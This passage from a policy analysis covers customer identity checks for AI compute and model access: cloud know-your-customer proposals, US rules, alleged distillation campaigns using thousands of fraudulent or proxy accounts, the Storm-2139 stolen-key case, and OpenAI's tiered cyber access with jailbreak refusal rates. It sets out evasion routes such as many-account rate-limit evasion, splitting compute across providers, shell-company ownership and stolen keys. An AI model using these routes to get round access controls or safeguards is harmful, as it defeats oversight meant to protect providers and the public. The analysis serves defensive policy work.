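Baker and colleagues reason that a rational Prover will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. In the earlier sampling example, the Verifier had about a 99.3 per cent chance of catching a forbidden model. Suppose it had only a 5 per cent chance of noticing a false customer record. A state that wanted to give its army access to a civilian model would then face a 5 per cent risk of discovery, and better proofs of inference would not raise that risk.

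People may be able to identify actors where hardware fails. A sales manager, for example, may know that the research institute on an invoice is really an army unit. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence among their six approaches, and consider all three applicable to every part of verification. However, they doubt that these methods would be robust against small-scale deployment, because so few people need to be involved. A secret arrangement for one customer may need only two or three.

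The separation is therefore easier to defend when a government regulates domestic companies than when a state verifies a rival. A government regulating domestic companies can demand their customer files, compare them with company registers and tax records, and prosecute anyone who falsifies them. It can reasonably leave authentication to the providers and audit them separately. A state verifying a rival has none of these powers. The rival controls the providers and may also control the registers that an auditor would use to test their files. A treaty between the two states that restricted a model to certain users would need a way to verify the customer records as well as the chips.

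## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

Customer files help a government only if someone has verified the customers' identities. In 2023, US law did not require cloud providers to do this before renting out advanced AI chips. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a KYC scheme to fill this gap. The scheme covers customers who rent chips, mainly to train models. Companies that sell access to a finished model check their own customers separately.

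### What Egan and Heim propose

The scheme would apply only to customers whose total computation passes a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computation, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models. Later that year, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) supported the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the US government had just adopted in Executive Order 14110.

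A provider can estimate how close a customer is to the threshold from its billing records, which show the type of chip and the hours of use. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached it without completing the identity check would lose access. Such customers should rarely surprise a provider, because in 2023 even an order for more than 512 AI chips usually involved negotiations with the provider.

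The check resembles the one a bank makes when a company opens an account. The provider would record the company's name, legal form, registered office, tax number, directors and board members, and ask for proof of incorporation. For key staff and ultimate owners, it would record names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity document numbers. It would compare all this with government registers. The customer would also state in broad terms how it planned to use the chips, and the provider would watch for usage that did not match.

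Most of this information would stay with the provider. The government would define high-risk profiles and receive reports only on customers who matched one. Egan and Heim's examples of high-risk customers and requests include companies on the US Entity List (foreign parties that US firms may not supply with controlled goods without a licence), companies whose funding is unclear, and requests for far more computation than the leading models need. Some of their other indicators are much weaker, such as a director's affiliation with a research institute in a "country of concern", which many ordinary scientists would also have.

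A scheme for cloud customers could miss some of the largest developers, because a company that trains models in its own data centre isn't a customer of any cloud provider. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might keep equivalent records on themselves. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) go further and call for additional outside scrutiny wherever the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, since both would gain from a false report.

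### Four checks of unequal strength

Heim and colleagues also examined what providers could find out about their customers with the data and tools they had in 2024, and distinguished four checks.

| Check | What it establishes | Evidence | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Who the customer is | Names, addresses, payment details, identity documents, internet addresses | Likely feasible with a rigorous process, but customers can falsify much of the evidence |
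| Compute accounting | How much computation the customer used | Chip types and hours, as billed | Feasible, and very hard for the customer to falsify |
| Workload classification | Whether the customer is, for example, training a model or running one | Power use, network traffic, activity of the chips | Likely feasible for large workloads, but customers can disguise them at some cost in performance |
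| Detailed workload verification | Which data, model or safety test the customer used | The customer's code and data | Not possible unless the provider looks at the code or data |

A provider has better evidence of how much a customer computed than of who the customer is. This suits a rule about large training runs, where the need for further checks depends on the amount of computing. It is much less helpful for enforcing a limit on each actor, because a provider may bill a customer accurately under a false name.

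Classification is less certain than accounting. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using technical data from a research cluster. They caution that real workloads are more varied and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error leads to a false report to a regulator. If five of 1,000 customers were secretly training a large model, and a classifier were right 95 per cent of the time about both groups, it would flag nearly all of the five and about 50 innocent customers. The provider would have to ask every flagged customer for an explanation before reporting anyone.

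The fourth check has advanced most since 2024, thanks to cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve.

### Why a training threshold misses inference

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is far above anything that an individual user of a model is likely to reach. When a large training run keeps a chip of the Nvidia H100 class about 40 per cent busy, the chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The time one such chip would need to reach the threshold is

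10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million hours.

Heim and Egan spread this work over 48,000 chips for 60 days, which they estimate would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour.

A common rule of thumb for inference is two operations per token for each active parameter (each of the model's internal numbers used to produce the token). A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 2 × 10¹⁷ for a million tokens, which is one 500-millionth of the threshold. At the speed and price above, a million tokens would occupy one chip for a little over eight minutes and cost about 70 cents. Chips often work less efficiently during inference, but even a tenfold difference would hardly matter here.

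The actor with 20 accounts in the earlier example sent 200,000 requests a day. If every exchange were as long as the one in the log entry, about 39,000 tokens, the actor would use about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations a day and take about 175 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A threshold low enough to catch one day of this activity would correspond to about $5,400 of chip rental, so providers would have to investigate the owners of many ordinary businesses.

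Besides, this actor would probably buy answers from a model provider instead of renting chips itself. The provider might in turn rent the chips. A provider that ran 10,000 H100-class chips at the same speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, even if it trained no models. The check would identify the provider but not its customer, the actor with 20 accounts. Egan and Heim knew of this limit in their scheme and explicitly left inference for later work.

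Even a customer who trains a model can stay below the threshold by dividing the work. Some US bank customers similarly split large cash sums across days or accounts, a practice called structuring, because banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. An AI developer might rent 48,000 chips from each of five providers in turn, for 12 days each, and no provider would record more than a fifth of 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers monitor the rate of computation as well as the total, since a customer who rents 48,000 chips at once is conspicuous even if the rental is short.

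Providers could also compare their customer lists. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would show them which names appear on both lists without revealing the others, although Egan and Heim note that US competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. The comparison would miss a developer that used a different company for each rental, unless the providers first discovered that the companies had the same owner.

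### Finding the owner

A certificate of incorporation shows that a company exists, but not who controls it. Egan and Heim follow the US Treasury in defining a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. If five associates hold 20 per cent each, none meets the ownership test. The provider then has to find out who exercises substantial control, which a share register may not show. Shell companies, which have no business of their own, can add layers of ownership in other countries.

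Egan and Heim expected some help from a US rule that would require companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury from January 2024. They did not expect it to stop determined actors from hiding, and they proposed that government investigators make their own spot checks. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the rule. Heim and colleagues point to banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer. A provider could afford this for a few customers who each spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

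Foreign subsidiaries pose a different problem, because all their documents may be genuine. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company has a Singaporean address and registration, so a rule based only on the customer's location would treat it as Singaporean. Regulators therefore also need to check where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. This check would still miss an independent Singaporean firm that trains a model for a client in Shanghai.

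Some customers are resellers, which rent chips from one company and rent them to another. As with shadow APIs, the original provider's records end with the reseller. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate such arrangements where relevant. If every reseller had to identify its own customers, the records could in principle be linked, but one careless reseller would leave a gap in them.

A reported case from Indonesia shows that the intermediary may know who its customer is. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, an article in Polish, summarises findings by the Wall Street Journal about INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. INF Tech reportedly rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia chips that US export controls barred it from buying. The deal is said to be worth as much as $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese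 customer.

If this second-hand account is right, a stricter identity check by the operator would have made no difference. The name would have been useful only to an authority with the power to stop the rental. The deal might also have stayed below a training threshold for a long time. Even if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, two and a half times the H100 figure above, 2,300 of them would need about 500 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

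### US rules on cloud customers

The US government began work on identity checks before it had any rules on large AI models. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks in the SolarWinds attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers, storage and similar equipment) to verify the identity of foreign customers. Allison and Triolo (2024) recount in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that the work stalled early in the Biden administration after the industry objected. Executive Order 14110 revived it in October 2023 and added a requirement that providers report large training runs by foreign customers.

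The Commerce Department's draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed in January. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), its two main duties would have required providers to run an identification programme for foreign customers and to report transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The identification requirement applied to all foreign customers, not only those who wanted AI chips, and according to the Bureau it would also have bound the providers' foreign resellers. The Bureau could also have imposed "special measures", such as ordering a provider to close a malicious customer's account.

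Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024. Instead, President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the mandate for the reporting duty. The revocation left Order 13984 in place, so the original instruction on identity checks survived. A newer bill, the Cloud Security Act, suggests that the reporting duty never took effect. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One sponsor said that providers needed "legal clarity" to do so, which they would probably not need if they already had to report.

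Since 2025 the government has approached remote access mainly through export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide system of chip controls, was partly an attempt to keep China from using data centres in other countries, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. At the same time, it issued guidance warning chip suppliers and cloud providers that existing controls could require a licence, for example when a provider knows it is helping a Chinese party train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

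A narrower rule, which the Bureau published in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It lets the Bureau approve, case by case, exports of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to China and Macau. The exporter must certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them. The rule avoids two of the weaknesses described above, since it does not rely only on the user's address and expressly covers inference as well as training.

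The Chinese buyer checks the users itself. The Bureau requires an independent, US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in the deal to test the chips, but its explanation of the rule describes no comparable outside test of the buyer's customer checks. US officials will see the procedures the buyer has promised to follow, but they may have little way of telling whether it follows them.

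Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled chips directly, with licences and penalties. The Bureau does not regard cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

| Measure | Whom it concerns | Status |
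|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 | Foreign customers of US infrastructure providers | Signed January 2021; not affected by the revocation of Order 14110 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Foreigners who train large models on US infrastructure, among others | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | All foreign customers, including those of foreign resellers | Proposed January 2024; comments closed that April |
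| Export-control guidance | Parties that train models for certain military or weapons purposes | Issued May 2025 under existing rules |
| H200 export rule | Remote users of chips exported to China and Macau | In force since 15 January 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign remote users of controlled technology | Passed the House 369–22 on 12 January 2026; then still needed the Senate and the president |
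| Cloud Security Act | Customers whom a provider suspects of misuse | Introduced 26 June 2026 |

More changes are likely. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In July the Bureau still planned to issue an AI export-control plan within the year, as MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026) reports.

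These measures reflect a disagreement about whether to watch foreign customers or exclude them. Heim and Egan favour watching most of them, and would deny large amounts of computation only to specific parties such as those on the Entity List. They argue that a provider can switch off rented chips at any time, whereas a government cannot recall chips it has allowed a company to export. A general ban would also push Chinese developers towards suppliers that the United States cannot observe. The ability to switch off chips is a strong reason to prefer rental to sale, but a weaker reason to allow rental at all, because a customer who has finished training can download the model and keep it after the provider closes the account.

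### Objections and replies

Many comments on the 2024 proposal came from the companies that would have had to carry it out. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to users who value the privacy and security of sensitive information. ITIF, a US technology think tank, likewise argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing customer records would pose new privacy risks. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme relies on billing data and never requires a provider to look at a customer's code or data. This protects the privacy of the customer's work, but the home addresses and identity numbers of people named in the customer records could still leak. Applying identity checks only above a high threshold keeps the number of such people small. The 2024 proposal set no threshold for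 these checks, and Heim and colleagues do not defend that omission.

Cost is also a reasonable worry, given an estimate, cited by Egan and Heim, that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that some companies told the Commerce Department they already took precautions against misuse and that taking more would be unduly expensive. Egan and Heim answer that fewer than a dozen actors train models on the scale of 10²⁶ operations, and that a provider already investigates a customer who wants to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Their answer is convincing at that threshold, but it would not apply to a scheme for inference, which would have to cover customers who spend a few thousand dollars.

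Companies may not comply even when compliance is cheap. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks met them. Egan and Heim recount that reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, although customers also became more evasive.

Foreign governments may object to US companies collecting information on their citizens and passing it to the US government. Allison and Triolo describe a report in which French AI experts warned President Macron that the US plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The power to cut off foreign customers adds to the concern. Allison and Triolo suggest instead that developers report to their own governments, which would exchange selected information under agreed criteria. Heim and colleagues similarly propose that US providers could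 report an allied country's customers to that country's government. Either arrangement could work among allies, but would do little about a customer whose own government wants to conceal the work, and the export controls are aimed mainly at rival governments.

Finally, customers may move to foreign providers. ITIF and several of the companies Akin Gump cites raised this possibility. Heim and Egan accept it and add that US providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to escape the rules. In the short term, Heim and Egan expect data-protection laws and the need for nearby data centres to keep many customers from moving. Three US companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also held about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo.

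For the longer term, Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. They compare this with access to the US banking system, which depends on compliance with international rules against money laundering. The H200 rule already applies a version of this to individual buyers. The threat of withholding chips works only while buyers cannot get comparable ones elsewhere, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that carrying it out could damage the US chip industry. The threat also gives buyers a reason to promise identity checks but little reason to perform them well, especially if a thorough check would lose them a customer.

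## Anthropic's report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts

A company that sells access to a finished model usually knows much less about its customers than one that rents out thousands of chips. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of exploiting this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and answers) with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so none of the three could have become a customer honestly.

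The companies allegedly wanted Claude's answers as training data for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to competitors distilling Claude without permission.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
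| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, signs from the infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Metadata is information about a request other than its content, such as when it was sent and the network address it came from. Anthropic does not specify which metadata it used.

The companies allegedly reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic does not say whether these 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000. If they are, most of the 24,000 belonged to a reseller, and some of their users may have had no connection to the three companies.

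### Why a limit on each account stops little

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but an account active for 30 days would have needed only about 22 exchanges a day to reach 670. An office worker who relies on a chatbot might send as many. Existing rate limits allow far more. Ansari reports that Anthropic's lowest tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, so an account could send 670 prompts of 1,000 tokens in under 25 minutes.

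If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 requests a day, one account would have needed about 438 years to send 16 million requests, but 24,000 accounts could have sent them in a week. To make the 24,000 accounts take a year, Anthropic would have had to limit each one to fewer than two requests a day, which few ordinary customers would accept.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so it must have averaged more than 3,400 per account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives figures for several later campaigns. The last column below shows exchanges per account per day.

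| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 850 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai), one operation | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 5,380 | Nearly 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

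A limit of 100 requests a day per account would have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, but the average account in the other two campaigns would never have reached it. Alibaba could still have kept up its peak rate by spreading its requests over 30,000 accounts, and one proxy service had already run nearly that many. The limit would also have hurt honest customers who automate their requests, since a coding agent can easily send hundreds in a day.

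What constrains an actor in a Sybil attack is the price of another account. If the actor needs *E* exchanges, gets *n* of them from each account before it reaches a limit or a ban, and pays *a* for each account, the accounts cost

(*E* ÷ *n*) × *a*.

At an invented price of $5 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $120,000, or less than one cent per exchange. If identity checks raised the price to $200, the accounts would cost $4.8 million, or 30 cents per exchange. Stricter limits and quicker bans also raise the total, because they reduce the number of exchanges an actor gets from each account. But while accounts are nearly free, an actor can respond to a strict limit by opening more of them. A credential that each person could obtain only once would make that much harder.

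### From matching accounts to a named company

Anthropic had to notice that accounts were acting together and work out who was behind them before it could accuse a company. Proving this to anyone else is a separate task, and good evidence of coordination may be no help in identifying who is responsible.

Coordination can be visible even when every request looks innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send that, but Anthropic treats the requests as a campaign when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability. In the Alibaba case, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), more than 3,500 accounts shared one fixed prompt, which let Anthropic attribute the activity to a single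 effort.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Everyone who uses a particular app may send the same built-in prompt, students at one university may share a network address, and an employer may pay for many accounts with one card. Several signs together are stronger evidence that the accounts are linked. A provider that is confident of the link can apply a single limit to the whole group without knowing anyone's name.

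But the group may not be a single actor. Anthropic found that some of the accounts behind Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and that a reseller had shared one account among more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, which include the smallpox virus. Counting each account as one actor would combine the three companies into one customer and the reseller's customers into another.

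Anthropic identified the companies partly from metadata that linked requests to individual employees. This evidence is specific, but employees might use Claude for their own projects. The volume helps to rule this out for Moonshot, since 3.4 million exchanges are hard to explain as a private project. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less conclusive, although the shared payment methods also suggest an organised effort.

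Some of the evidence against MiniMax is more circumstantial. Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product roadmap, and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Both observations are consistent with a company collecting training data, but any heavy user might switch quickly to a better model. The attribution therefore depends mainly on the metadata and infrastructure evidence, which Anthropic does not describe in detail.

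Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence", in some cases with support from industry partners that had seen the same actors. It does not give a probability or say how often such attributions are wrong.

The difficulty is illustrated by a later claim, made in September, that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company to collect exchanges with American models. In support, Anthropic pointed out that the service offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none from China. However, an independent reseller might offer the same selection, because its customers cannot easily buy those models elsewhere. Anthropic also does not explain how it learned who owned the shell company, which account records alone would rarely show.

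Even perfect evidence might not identify a single actor. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. Moonshot, for its part, wanted to satisfy a customer, and it saved at least some of the forwarded exchanges for training. Checking the account holder's identity might have revealed only the proxy service. The user could not have presented a credential to Anthropic either, because the user thought Kimi was answering.

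Outsiders cannot check most of these claims. Anthropic's February post contains no logs or account identifiers, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) notes that the industry partners are unnamed. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold logs, since they contain customers' data and could show evaders how it detects them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that Anthropic still gave more detail than OpenAI had when making similar accusations. An independent auditor could inspect the records in confidence, but neither of Anthropic's two publications mentions one.

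### Replies and doubts

None of the three companies had responded publicly or answered journalists' questions when TechInformed reported February's accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Their silence is not evidence for or against the claims.

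A Chinese rebuttal appeared in June, after Reuters saw a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. His criticisms concern Anthropic's motives and its objection to distillation, and leave open who ran the accounts. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of training on exchanges with Claude bought from data vendors.

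Anthropic has a stake in the accusations because it competes with the accused companies. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) also notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. In its February post, Anthropic uses the accusations to defend those restrictions, arguing that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends significantly on copying American models and so does not show that export controls have failed. Anthropic's stake doesn't make the account figures false, but it gives outsiders a reason to want independent evidence.

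Fortune (2026) reported that critics have also asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that artists, authors and media organisations are suing US AI companies for using their work as training data. These are reasonable questions about whether distillation is wrong. But a regulator enforcing a limit on an actor's use would face the same problem even if distillation were acceptable, because an actor with thousands of false accounts can exceed the limit for any purpose.

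### Further allegations and the response

OpenAI had made similar accusations earlier in February, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. On 23 April the White House published a memo by Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he accused actors based in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reported that he also referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

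On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Two days later, Anthropic accused seven companies in its September report. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the total it had reported in February.

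Five companies appear on both lists. The agencies' list also includes StepFun, and Anthropic's also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence. If they did, the overlap is weaker corroboration than it would be from two independent investigations.

The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 appeared. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but not within that period. The error may be small, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory as proof. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, whereas EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points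 out that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

The main practical response has been to share information. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity so they can recognise campaigns that each sees only in part. However, if one provider wrongly links a customer to a campaign and shares the indicator, that customer could lose access everywhere.

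Anthropic has also tightened its identity checks. In February it announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most often. By September it could require identity verification from any account that showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed. The agencies likewise recommend stronger identity verification, and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions with usage as heavy as a company's, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the intrusion, but an account that makes a few ordinary-looking requests a day may never be checked unless something else links it to a campaign.

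The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, or to route those customers' requests to weaker models without telling them. This carries a greater risk for innocent customers, because they may never find out that their answers were degraded, whereas a customer banned by mistake can complain. Researchers who use shadow APIs, as the 187 academic papers did, might be among those affected, because their requests would arrive through the same kind of reseller.

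### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 case

According to Anthropic, proxy services use stolen keys as well as accounts under false names. A stolen key gives access to a genuine account, whose owner may have passed every identity check.

Microsoft brought a civil case in the United States against one group, which it calls Storm-2139, that allegedly used stolen keys. The keys gave customers access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate illicit content. It then found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

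Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them; and users, who made the images. The images included sexual depictions of celebrities without their consent. A thief who made more ordinary requests would probably have been harder to notice. Microsoft's court papers describe three users who gained access unlawfully but did not appear to generate any forbidden content.

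In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people whose names it did not know. The court let it seize a website central to the operation. The seizure prompted members to speculate online about each other's identities, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. On 27 February 2025, about seven months after Microsoft discovered the misuse, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

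Microsoft could tell from login records which keys the group had used, but to find the people it also relied on a lawsuit, a seized website and informants. Informants may lie to shift the blame, and the complaint contains allegations, not court findings. Still, Microsoft made its accusations in court, where the defendants could contest them and Microsoft would have to prove them. Anthropic has published its accusations against the Chinese companies without submitting its evidence to a comparable test.

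A provider can cancel a stolen key without knowing who took it, but it first has to notice the theft, which can take time. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals used a company's stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. If a law limited each actor's use, the thief's requests would count towards the victim's allowance, which might run out, and not towards the thief's own.

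Microsoft made the least progress identifying the people who requested the images. The complaint lists seven alleged users of the service, four by an online alias and three only by the country where they seemed to live. One of the emails to Microsoft's lawyers described a single proxy with more than 3,500 users.

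## Restricted access to the most capable models

A provider can check customers before giving them access to its most dangerous features, rather than tracing them after something has gone wrong. OpenAI has done this for cybersecurity since 5 February 2026, when it launched a pilot programme alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI addressed the problem described earlier, that a defender and an attacker can send identical requests. It decided to verify who was asking and relax its filters for the people it trusted.

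In April OpenAI added more tiers for users willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security work, for the highest tier. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and since August it has had two tiers, Blue and Red.

### What each tier unlocks

When an ordinary customer asks for help with hacking, software separate from the model screens the request for signs of misuse, and the model itself may refuse because OpenAI has trained it to refuse some tasks. Blue relaxes the screening on certain models. Red also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

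Red access allows far more of the riskiest cyber work than Blue access does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how the company's models handled its own set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. These requests were unusually risky, so the test gives little indication of how much Blue access helps with routine defensive work.

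OpenAI tightened the rules because of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI promised in *Path to Astra* (2026) that access through Blue would follow. It now relaxes Astra's safeguards for Blue users only if they belong to an organisation with Red approval. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, requires Red itself, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. Individuals could still obtain Red in August. OpenAI no longer accepts their applications, though a few individuals have access as an exception.

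These gates help only if the ordinary version refuses people who have not passed them, because an attacker who can trick that version does not need to forge an identity document. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules, and Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards may stop an answer or lead the company to restrict the account.

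### What applicants have to prove

OpenAI publishes the conditions for individuals in its troubleshooting guide, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* covers organisations.

| | Individuals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults with an eligible paid plan, in regions where OpenAI offers the programme | Businesses; governments use a separate form |
| Proof of identity | An identity check | An intake form, then a "Know Your Business" check through Persona, a company that verifies identities |
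| Protection against stolen credentials | Two secure sign-in methods, at least one of them a physical security key | Single sign-on for Red; for GPT-6 Cyber through the API, normally also a list of permitted network addresses |
| Highest tier open to applicants | Blue | Red, with a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Who turns access on | The user | An administrator, for chosen employees or projects |

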